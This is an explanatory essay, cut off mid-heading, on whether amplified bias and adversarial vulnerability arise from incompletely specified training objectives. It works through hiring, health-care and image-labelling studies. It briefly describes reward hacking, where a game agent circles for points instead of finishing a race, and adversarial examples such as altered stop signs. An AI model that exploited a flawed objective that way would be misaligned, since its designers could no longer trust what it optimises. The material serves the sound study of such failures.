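# Amplified bias and adversarial vulnerability as side effects of incompletely specified objectives

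## The claim and the terms it uses

Developers of machine learning systems rarely write out the behaviour they want rule by rule. They choose an objective, which is a quantity a computer can calculate, and an algorithm adjusts the system to optimise it. This quantity usually stands in for something harder to express. A firm that wants capable staff may only have records of whom it hired before, and a video platform that wants satisfied viewers may count the minutes they watch. When the objective differs from what the developers want, training favours the objective. AI safety researchers call this a specification problem. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a boat in a racing video game that earned more points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, than by finishing the race.

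In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020, revised October 2021), Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar suggest that two well-known faults of AI systems, amplified bias and adversarial vulnerability, may both occur when a system optimises "incorrect or incompletely specified objectives". They write that these faults "can be treated as serious side effects that require entire model redesign". A system amplifies bias when it treats groups of people more unequally than the records it learned from do. It is adversarially vulnerable when an opponent can make it fail by choosing its inputs.

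### Where the remark stands

The article is a survey of negative side effects, defined as undesired effects of a system's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. It mainly covers machines that act in physical space. A typical example, which the same three researchers use in a companion paper, is a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible. Its designers gave it no information about what happens to a rug when a box slides over it, so the robot takes the short route and dirties the rug.

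The claim about bias and attacks appears only in the last item of a list of open questions, under the heading "Beyond safety and control", just before the survey's conclusion. That item first proposes that researchers look at side effects of recommender systems and decision-support software. The sentence about bias and attacks follows, with references to other people's work on both. The survey contains no argument for the sentence and no experiment that bears on it. Its introduction excludes side effects that stem from intentional adversarial attacks, so its analysis does not cover the part of the claim about attacks.

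The safest date for the remark is 2021. Saisubramanian posted the preprint on 24 August 2020, replaced it four days later, and replaced it again on 18 October 2021 with a file about 50% larger. Saisubramanian and colleagues published the finished article in *AI Magazine* in 2022. The paragraph containing the remark cites a 2021 paper on fair clustering, so its present wording can't date from August 2020. The August 2020 versions may have contained an earlier wording, but the submission record doesn't show whether they did.

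Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein returned to the idea once, at the end of *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), a longer technical paper submitted in December 2021. They list amplified bias and increased vulnerability among the "other forms of side effects" that they plan to address in future, and again connect both to incompletely specified objectives. This time they don't use the word "incorrect" or mention redesign.

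The claim is worth examining because it has practical consequences. If it is right, a team that finds amplified bias or adversarial vulnerability in its product should look at the objective first and expect to rebuild. But the claim is a remark about future work, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a theorem.

### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence makes three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

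- **Cause.** Amplified bias and increased vulnerability arise from an objective that is wrong or has gaps.
- **Class.** Both outcomes belong among negative side effects, and among the serious ones.
- **Remedy.** The right response is to redesign the whole model.

The three claims are hedged to different degrees. The first, about the cause, uses the words "may occur when". It is true if an incompletely specified objective sometimes causes these faults, and it leaves room for other causes, such as biased data, weak architectures or programming errors. A stronger reading, that the objective is the usual or main cause, would be the most useful to an engineer, but it goes beyond the wording. The second claim, that the faults "can be treated as" side effects, proposes a way to classify them. It can be tested by asking whether the faults fit the definition of a side effect and whether classifying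 them this way helps anyone work better. The third claim uses the verb "require", without a hedge.

The claim about the cause can also be true when the claim about the remedy is false, and vice versa. If a faulty objective did make a system biased, a small correction might still cure it. Redesign might be the only cure for a fault that came from the way engineers built the network, not from the objective, but the remedy would then be right for a different reason from the one given.

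### Intended and stated objectives

The *intended objective* is what the designers or users want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *stated objective* is what training actually optimises. Rudner and Toner make the same distinction between an "ideal specification" and a "design specification", and add a third level, the "revealed specification", which is how the system behaves once people use it.

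Their hiring example is a tool Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company trained it on the résumés of people it had hired. The intended objective was to rate strong candidates highly, but the stated objective amounted to rating candidates highly if they resembled earlier hires. After several months, the engineers found that the tool marked down résumés with wording associated with women, such as "women's" in "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon ever relied on the ratings.

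A simplified scorer of this sort is enough to introduce the vocabulary of training.

- The *training data* are the examples from which the system learns, here a file of old résumés, each with a label that records whether the firm hired the person.
- The *loss* is a number that measures how far the system's outputs are from the labels, and training changes the system so as to make it small.
- A *reward* does the same job with the sign reversed, as a number that training makes large, and developers use it mostly for systems that learn by acting and receiving feedback.
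- A *held-out test* is a set of examples that developers keep back from training and use afterwards to check how the system does on cases it has not met.

In symbols, write x for a résumé and let the label y be 1 if the firm hired the applicant and 0 if it did not. The scorer is a function f that turns x into a number. With n old résumés in the file, training searches for the f that minimises the average loss:

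(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for the distance between a score and its label. The formula is the system's entire objective. It doesn't include the quality of anyone's work, because y records the firm's decision rather than the person's performance. It also has no term for gender or for the possibility that an applicant wrote x with the scorer in mind. The held-out test doesn't reveal these omissions, because its résumés come from the same file and carry the same kind of label, so a scorer that copies the firm's old preferences does well on them.

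### Incorrect and incomplete objectives

The 2021 remark speaks of objectives that are incorrect or incompletely specified, and the difference matters for what a repair has to do.

An *incorrect objective* measures the wrong quantity. The hiring scorer's objective is incorrect because it measures resemblance to past hires rather than ability. A scorer with zero loss would reproduce every past decision, including the bad ones, and better training would only bring it closer to doing so.

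An *incomplete objective* leaves out something that the designers care about, so good and bad solutions can score alike. If the firm corrected its mistake by replacing the label with a sound measure of how well each person did the job after two years, the loss would still contain nothing about whether a score may depend on membership of a women's club, or whether an applicant can raise it by pasting in stock phrases. Two scorers could then reach the same loss and the same result on the held-out test, even if one relied on the experience that applicants describe and the other relied partly on turns of phrase that happened to go with that experience. When many different models do equally well on the stated objective but behave differently in use, the problem is called *underspecification*.

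We can tell the two apart by considering which systems would get the best possible score. If the objective is incorrect, the system that gets it is bad, but if the objective is incomplete, several systems get it and some of them are fine. An objective can have both defects, as the original hiring scorer does.

Both defects are mismatches between what people want and what they wrote down. A system's behaviour can also fail to match the stated objective, for instance because the system had too few examples to learn from. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, either because of a failure unrelated to specification or because its designers meant harm or did not care. The cause claim cannot explain such cases.

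### Reproduced and amplified bias

A system *reproduces* bias when its outputs repeat a disparity in its training data. It *amplifies* bias when its outputs link a group to an outcome more strongly than its training data did. If developers made the system by training an existing model further, the comparison can also be with that existing model.

Suppose a firm's records cover 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, and the firm hired 30 of the men and 20 of the women, a gap of ten percentage points. A scorer that recommends 30 men and 20 women from a similar pool reproduces the bias. One that recommends 35 men and 15 women amplifies it, since the gap is now twenty points, although the total is still 50. One that recommends 27 men and 23 women reduces the bias without removing it.

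Each case compares the system's output with the record, which may itself be unfair. In this example, equal treatment would have meant equal numbers, so even the scorer that only copies the file is unfair to the women. Reproduced bias is therefore harmful too, and a large disparity that a system copies can hurt more people than a small one that it magnifies. With amplified bias, the data account for only part of the disparity, and something in the system's training or use has added the rest.

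The Amazon case shows how easily reproducing a bias can be confused with amplifying it. Rudner and Toner write that the tool "learned to mimic" the gender disparity in the company's hiring, which describes reproduction. Showing amplification would require comparing the gap in the tool's ratings with the gap in the hiring records, and they give neither figure.

### Vulnerability and attack

A system has an *adversarial vulnerability* if an opponent can make it fail by choosing small or unusual inputs. An *attack* exploits that vulnerability. This usage agrees with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks as methods that exploit vulnerabilities in the development, training or deployment of a system. It uses the term *adversarial example* for an input that someone has modified so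 that a trained model misclassifies it or misbehaves. In one well-known case, researchers altered images of stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed limit signs.

If the hiring scorer gives extra credit for certain phrases whatever the applicant's experience, it is vulnerable from the day the firm starts using it. An attack happens only when an applicant finds this out and fills a résumé with those phrases, so a system with no recorded attacks can still be vulnerable. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a workshop of security and AI specialists, reported that vulnerabilities in machine learning were pervasive at a time when most attacks on them had taken place in research settings. The 2021 remark about "increased vulnerability to attacks" refers to the vulnerability itself. The number of attacks would be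 a poor measure of it, since that depends just as much on who has a motive.

The boundary between an attack and ordinary behaviour is not always sharp. Musser and colleagues borrow a definition from conventional software security, in which a vulnerability is a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not anyone has spelled that policy out. For AI systems, the policy is often unclear. They mention people who wear sunglasses to hinder facial recognition, which might be an attack or might be ordinary behaviour that the designers should have expected. Applicants who adapt their wording to the job advertisement are a similar case. Whether they are exploiting a weakness or simply writing a good application depends on what the firm wanted its scores to reflect, which the stated objective may not specify.

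Their definition is also wider than the one used here, because it includes flaws that arise between a model and the software or sensors around it. The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that corrupt training data or extract private information from a model. The two works on attacks that I would expect an objective to affect are narrower in scope.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar cite two studies alongside their remark, one of altered images in the physical world and one of game-playing agents whose opponents learn to defeat them. In both, an opponent chooses the inputs that a finished system receives, and this report uses "vulnerability" in that sense.

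### Patch and redesign

A *patch* is a repair that leaves the target, the training data and the architecture unchanged. A *redesign* changes what the system optimises, what it learns from, how it is built or what it is allowed to decide. For the hiring scorer, a filter that strips the word "women's" from a résumé before scoring is a patch, and so is a limit on the gap between the shares of men and women it recommends. The firm redesigns the system if it replaces the hiring label with a measure of job performance, collects new records, or confines the tool to sorting applications that a recruiter then reads in full.

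Adding a penalty to the loss is a borderline case because it literally changes what training optimises. This report treats it as a patch because the original target remains unchanged. For example, a model that scores job applicants, with a penalty for unequal recommendations, still learns to pick people who resemble past hires.

Expense does not distinguish a patch from a redesign. In ordinary software, a patch is a small change that removes a flaw, but Musser and colleagues warn that "patching" an AI model may mean retraining it at considerable expense, or may not be feasible at all. Retraining the same architecture on the same data towards the same target, with one penalty added, is still a patch, however expensive it is. Moving a decision from the scorer to a recruiter is a redesign, even if it takes very little computing.

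The phrase "entire model redesign" is also ambiguous, because "model" means different things in different fields. Saisubramanian and colleagues work in automated planning, where an agent's model describes its task: the situations it can be in, the actions it can take, how those actions change the situation, and the reward. Redesigning such a model can include rewriting the objective. Musser and colleagues use "AI model" for the parameters that training produces, and "AI system" for the combination of model, software, sensors and rules. In their usage, a team could replace the entire model without changing the faulty objective.

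## Finding what an objective leaves out

Before a team decides whether to replace a model or its objective, it needs to know whether the objective is at fault. It can start by writing the intended objective next to the stated one. The first describes the decision that the system will inform, and the second specifies the exact variable, the data set it comes from and the period it covers.

The stated objective can be hard to find. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use algorithms in health care, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) imagine an auditor who asks a team what its "risk engine" predicts. The team lead answers that it predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material states that it predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. The team uses the scores to find patients whose health is likely to get worse. The guide calls medical costs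 the "actual target" and worsening health the "ideal target", which correspond to the stated and the intended objective.

Comparing the two can turn up three kinds of gap.

- The target is wrong, such as cost in place of need, which makes the objective incorrect.
- An attribute is missing. The objective is incomplete, and the system can sacrifice what it omits.
- The solution is undetermined. The objective is again incomplete, and the result is underspecification.

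No audit of this kind will find everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, because both have to translate their goals into terms that someone can carry out, and there are limits to how well they can do this. The paper calls fairness and bias in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems", meaning that the system follows a reward that differs from people's true welfare. This classification comes close to the 2021 remark's claim about cause, but it doesn't show how often a faulty objective is the cause of a system's bias. To find that out, we need cases in which researchers could inspect the objective itself.

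### Cost in place of health need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can usually see only such a product's output, but this group had its inputs, scores and objective, as well as records of the patients' later health.

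The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers' sample from 2013 to 2015 covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

To look for bias, they compared patients with equal scores. If R is the score and H a measure of health, an unbiased score satisfies

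E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where E stands for the average. In other words, a given score should correspond to the same degree of illness whatever the patient's race. It did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings pointed the same way: at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

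The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did this well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the barriers that poorer patients face in getting care, and to discrimination and mistrust between Black patients and the health system. Because of this difference in spending, an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

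To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a correction. They kept replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm has in advance, so 46.5% is not a result that a repaired algorithm achieved.

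An experiment with other labels came closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new predictors on the hospital's own data, without using race, and varied only the label. They then looked at the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile in a held-out third of the data.

| Label that the predictor learned | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
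|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, while the group's share of costs fell by about four percentage points. Predictions from the three labels were highly correlated, and a developer could have defended any of the labels as sensible.

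The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been drawn at random from the same bands of scores. If the hospital had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the sample, the inputs and the training process and replacing only the label, with an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This counts as a redesign because the target changed. The measure of bias somewhat favors the new label, because it counts chronic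 conditions and a label that partly predicts health should do well on that count.

The study is strong evidence that an incorrect objective can make a system biased, but weaker evidence about *amplified* bias. The scores tracked costs about equally well in both groups, so the algorithm carried the disparity in the costs it had learned from into a decision about health without enlarging it.

Like the hiring scorer, the algorithm would have passed a routine accuracy test, and it would have passed for both groups. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues report that, in their work with dozens of organisations, algorithms far more often predicted the wrong target than predicted the right target poorly for some groups. Those organisations had asked for help, so their algorithms may not represent algorithms in general. The researchers found the same fault outside health care, where lenders have data on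 income but not on creditworthiness, and courts have data on arrests but not on crimes.

### Attributes that the objective omits

Relabelling the scores would not complete the audit, because a count of chronic conditions measures need but omits other things a health system may care about, such as how much each patient would gain from the programme. The harm from an omission depends on what happens to the missing attribute as the system increases the ones it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

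In the model, a robot acts on behalf of a person who cares about L attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. The person's true utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the world reaches the limit, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a *proxy utility* that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L. It then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy, stopping at the maximum or continuing indefinitely if there is none.

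In an example with invented numbers, a video platform affects two attributes of its viewers' lives, watch time s₁ and well-being s₂, subject to the constraint s₁ + s₂ ≤ 16. If x is positive, x units of either attribute are worth 2(√(1 + x) − 1), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If x is negative, they are worth x, so every unit of harm counts in full. True utility is the sum of the two values. The platform starts from 3 units of watch time and 13 of well-being, and optimises watch time alone.

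| Watch time (the proxy) | Well-being (omitted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | −8 | 0 |
| 35 | −19 | −9 |
| 99 | −83 | −65 |

The proxy improves in every row. True utility improves only until the two attributes are equal, because after that each additional unit of watch time is worth less than the well-being it displaces. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that true utility rises and then falls in the same way in a content recommendation example with four attributes. Their proxy includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. They get the same pattern whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

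If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will provably be at its lowest possible value, because the robot could convert anything above that minimum into more of the proxy. This need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable.

The main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least u. Suppose this set is *compact* for every u, which here means that every attribute is bounded within it. Then, for any u, however low, fully optimising a fixed proxy that omits an attribute brings utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee of unlimited loss fails for at least one proxy and one path of optimisation.

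Changing the example shows which assumptions carry the result.

Leaving well-being out of the objective harms viewers only if the platform has to reduce well-being to increase watch time. The harm also requires diminishing returns, or something with the same effect. If every unit of either attribute were always worth 1, the last row of the table would have a utility of 99 − 83 = 16, the same as the first row, and the viewers would lose nothing.

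How far well-being can fall matters just as much. If it could not fall below zero, the platform would end with 16 units of watch time and no well-being, and true utility would drop modestly, from 7.5 to 6.2. So "without limit" means that the loss can be arbitrarily large if things can get bad enough, and the theorem does not imply that every incomplete objective ends in catastrophe.

Finally, the robot has to keep optimising the same proxy as far as it can. A platform that stopped at 8 units of watch time would have left its viewers slightly better off than they were at the start.

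Designers have most control over this last assumption, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens when they relax it. They let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, since a careless robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in watch time, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, however, the person can guarantee an improvement by choosing a proxy made up of the attributes with the greatest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up:

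(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

At the start of the video example, the sensitivity is 0.5 for watch time and about 0.27 for well-being, so watch time is a good proxy. When both attributes reach 8, both sensitivities are one third and the person should stop. An auditor could therefore be right to approve the platform's objective at launch, and the same objective could be harmful a year later even if no one had changed it.

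Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

The theorem concerns an agent that reallocates limited resources, not bias or attacks specifically. Before applying it to a biased classifier, we would have to show that training can raise the score by sacrificing equal treatment. A score that developers derive from people's comparisons of chatbot answers omits whatever the comparisons don't reflect, and we would have to show a similar trade-off there. In some systems the omitted quality barely competes with the score, and then the theorem gives no reason to expect optimisation to reduce it.

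### Models that tie on the objective

When an omitted quality doesn't affect the score, whether the trained model has it depends on incidental features of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

One of their introductory examples uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 grows at a rate of 0.25 a day, and so does a disease with β = 0.35 and D = 10. Both therefore fit the early data equally well. Yet the model implies that about 15% of the population will be infectious at the peak if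 D is 4, and about 36% if D is 10. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the predicted peaks varied by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D at which they started the fitting.

Nobody can write down the set of tied models for a large neural network, so the researchers sampled from it. They trained the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the *random seed*, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting parameter values. They checked that the models had almost equal held-out scores, then gave them *stress tests*, which probe a particular behaviour that the held-out test doesn't cover. They took a large spread in stress-test results as a sign of underspecification, especially if the held-out scores didn't predict it and the differences were too systematic to be noise.

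"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an experiment with 50 trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier with far more pretraining data was more accurate on pixelated images, but accuracy still varied about nine times as much across its copies on those images as on the ordinary ones.

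The language experiments concern differences between groups. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a 340-million-parameter language model, from different seeds, then trained each copy further on specific tasks with 20 more seeds, which gave them 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test took a sentence about, for example, a doctor or a nurse walking, and measured the difference between its rated similarity to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They then correlated these differences with the actual percentage of women in each profession; a model that ignored gender would show no correlation.

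The 100 models did the task about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ones, but their reliance on gender ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. That range is about as wide as the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier research found across entirely different types of model. Accuracy and reliance on gender were only weakly related in both tasks (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so a developer could have had an equally accurate model with a much weaker stereotype, but nothing in the objective selected for one.

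A third experiment, on photographs of skin conditions, gave weaker evidence. Ten copies of a classifier varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could easily explain the variation for most skin types, and it looked systematic only for type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

A theoretical result shows that, in a simplified network with random internal features, an attacker who knows one model's features can find a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples that model's error but hardly affects other models with equal held-out error. An objective without a term for robustness can't be used to tell these models apart.

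This only partly supports the claim that an incomplete objective is the cause. D'Amour and colleagues emphasise that underspecification occurs even when the prediction task fits the purpose of the application well, and they attribute it to training data with too little information to separate good models from bad ones. We can still call the objective incomplete, because it leaves out the behaviour that the stress test measures. But adding different images or sentences to the training data might separate the models just as well as adding a term to the loss. The fault lies in the combination of loss, data and architecture, so someone who reads only the loss function will miss part of it.

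*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models trained from different seeds differ in the probabilities they assign to the next piece of text. During training, the models first converge sharply, then diverge, and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smallest never do. This suggests that scale removes some of the arbitrary differences between seeds. But these probabilities are close to what training optimises, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models could agree on that and still differ elsewhere. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that convergence was slower and less reliable for infrequent words.

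One obstacle to better evidence is the cost of training a language model many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 45 new training runs, with nine seeds at each of five sizes, so other researchers can study the effects of seeds without paying for training. The largest model has 410 million parameters, little more than BERT.

The test takes much less compute for models that developers take ready-made and train further, but researchers often skip it. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers in which more than half used seeds in a potentially risky way, 24 of them by relying on a single fixed seed. It also points out that average accuracy can hide disagreement about individual cases, and gives the example of two models that are each 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions. Such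 disagreement matters to a job applicant or a patient, who is affected by an individual prediction rather than by average accuracy.

### Telling the gaps apart

The three kinds of gap leave different traces, and an auditor can look for each with a separate comparison.

| Gap | Comparison | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Measure the intended quantity among people with equal scores | The system predicts its own label well, but the intended quantity differs between groups |
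| Missing attribute | Follow the attribute as optimisation raises the score | The attribute gets worse as the score gets better, whatever the seed |
| Undetermined solution | Retrain with new seeds and run stress tests | Held-out scores stay the same while stress-test results scatter |

A good first step is to retrain the model with new random seeds and compare how the copies fail. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which a model must behave badly to get the best possible score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so any model with the best score on that data had to use them. Copies that differ only in their seed should share such a defect. If every copy fails in the same way, the auditor should suspect a wrong target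 or a missing attribute. If only some do, the objective doesn't determine the behaviour, and one of the copies may already be a good model.

To tell whether the target is wrong or an attribute is missing, the auditor can change only the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A large change in the disparity suggests that the target is wrong. If the label is sound and the problem grows only as the system optimises harder, a missing attribute is more likely.

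A system can be biased without having any of these gaps. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the skin. The devices' algorithm aims at the right quantity but estimates it less accurately for Black patients, probably because its developers worked mainly with data from White patients. Checking accuracy separately for each group reveals the fault, and better data may fix it without changing the target. The claim that bias results from an incompletely specified objective does not apply to such cases.

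Agreement between models does not prove that an objective is complete. D'Amour and colleagues call their own method conservative because a handful of seeds explores only a small part of the set of tied models. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found a related problem with language models that write code, where the incomplete specification was the description of the programming task rather than a training objective. The researchers asked for several programs from the same vague description, on the theory that conflicts between the programs would expose the vagueness. Vague descriptions did produce more conflict on average. But for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the vague tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs behaved identically. The models had settled on one interpretation, and not always the one the user meant. Similarly, if an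 auditor retrains a hiring scorer ten times, all ten copies could favour the same turns of phrase, and the auditor would need to test those phrases to discover it.

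## Measuring whether a predictor amplifies bias

An audit can show that an objective omits equal treatment, but not whether the trained system enlarges the disparity in its data. The care-management algorithm reproduced a disparity in costs in its scores without enlarging it. Other predictors enlarge the disparity they learn from, and the simplest reason is arithmetic.

### How counting errors exaggerates a majority

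Suppose that 67% of the cooking pictures in a collection show a woman and 33% show a man, and that nothing in a picture helps a classifier tell which. If the classifier answers "woman" with probability q, its expected accuracy is

0.67q + 0.33(1 − q) = 0.33 + 0.34q

Guessing in proportion to the data means setting q to 0.67, which gives an accuracy of 0.67² + 0.33², or about 56%. Always answering "woman" gives 67%. Because accuracy rises with q, a classifier trained only to minimize errors does best by labeling every cook a woman. The share of women among cooks then goes from 67% in the data to 100% in the predictions, and it would also reach 100% if the data had a majority of only 51%.

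Most classifiers don't train on a count of errors. They usually minimise *cross-entropy*, a loss that depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives "woman" the probability q for every picture, its average cross-entropy is

−0.67 ln q − 0.33 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.67. Such a model is *calibrated*: of the pictures to which it gives a 67% chance of showing a woman, 67% do. Its probabilities repeat the disparity in the data and don't enlarge it. The enlargement comes afterwards, if the developers turn each probability into a label by taking the likelier answer, because 0.67 is above one half for every picture. In that case the fault lies in the rule for choosing labels, and an auditor who examined only the training loss would find nothing wrong with it.

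Real pictures contain some clues, which weakens the effect. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out by how much in an idealised case. The features of each class follow bell curves with the same spread, and the centres of the two classes lie D standard deviations apart. If the larger class makes up a share p of the data, the most accurate classifier possible assigns its label to a share

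1 − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For cooking pictures with p = 0.67, the formula gives these values:

| Distance between the classes (D) | Best possible accuracy | Share labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clues) | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 93% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 86% | 70% |
| 3 | 94% | 68% |

Leino and colleagues found roughly the predicted excess in four real data sets. In one, on diabetes, the larger class made up 66% of the data, and the classifier predicted it about eight percentage points too often. They call this kind of amplification unavoidable because correcting it would make a classifier that is already as accurate as possible less accurate. But developers who also want the predictions to match each class's share of the data can avoid it by giving up a little accuracy.

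The 2021 remark about the cause fits this part of the problem well, provided that "objective" covers the choice of labels as well as the training loss. The idealised classifier is already based on the exact distribution, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help.

### Gender in labelled photographs

The cooking figures come from imSitu, a collection of web photographs labelled with the activity in each picture and the people and things taking part. Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied it in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). After dropping activities that don't involve people, they had 212 activities and about 60,000 pictures. They also used 25,000 pictures from COCO, a standard collection for recognising objects, with 66 types of object. COCO has no gender labels, so they took gender from the words "man" and "woman" in the captions.

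Their models predicted gender together with the activity or the objects, using correlations between the labels as well as the picture itself. To measure bias, the researchers divided the number of pictures that combine an output o with a gender g by the number that combine o with either gender:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

They calculated b once from the training labels and once from the model's predictions on new pictures. If a gender accounted for more than half of an activity's examples in training and an even larger share in the predictions, the model had amplified the bias. Their overall score is the average of these changes in b.

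Men filled 33% of the cooking roles in training but 16% in the predictions, so women's lead over men doubled from 34 to 68 percentage points. The share of men among people "serving" fell from 40% to 12%. For "tuning", already 88% male in training, the model predicted only men. The average amplification was 5.0 points across all activities and 7.2 points for activities in which one gender had more than 70% of the training pictures. In COCO, the average amplification was 3.6 points.

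Amplification varied considerably around these averages. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, compared with 66% of the objects in COCO. Guessing the majority can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made nearly every lopsided activity more lopsided.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the amplification without retraining the model. They required the ratio of men to women for each activity, across all the new pictures, to stay within five percentage points of the training ratio. Because this rule applies to the whole set rather than to single pictures, their method runs for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the model labels every picture, then the method checks the ratios and lowers the scores of over-represented combinations.

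On held-out test images, average amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points in imSitu and from 4.0 to 2.1 in COCO. The models lost almost no accuracy, going from 24.14% to 24.01% in imSitu and from 45.40% to 45.38% in COCO. In the cooking example, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%, about a quarter of the way back to 33%.

The constraint is a patch that assumes developers can process pictures in large batches and that new pictures have the same mix of people and activities as the old ones. Even if it had worked perfectly, 67% of the predicted cooks would still have been women.

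### A measure that separates two directions

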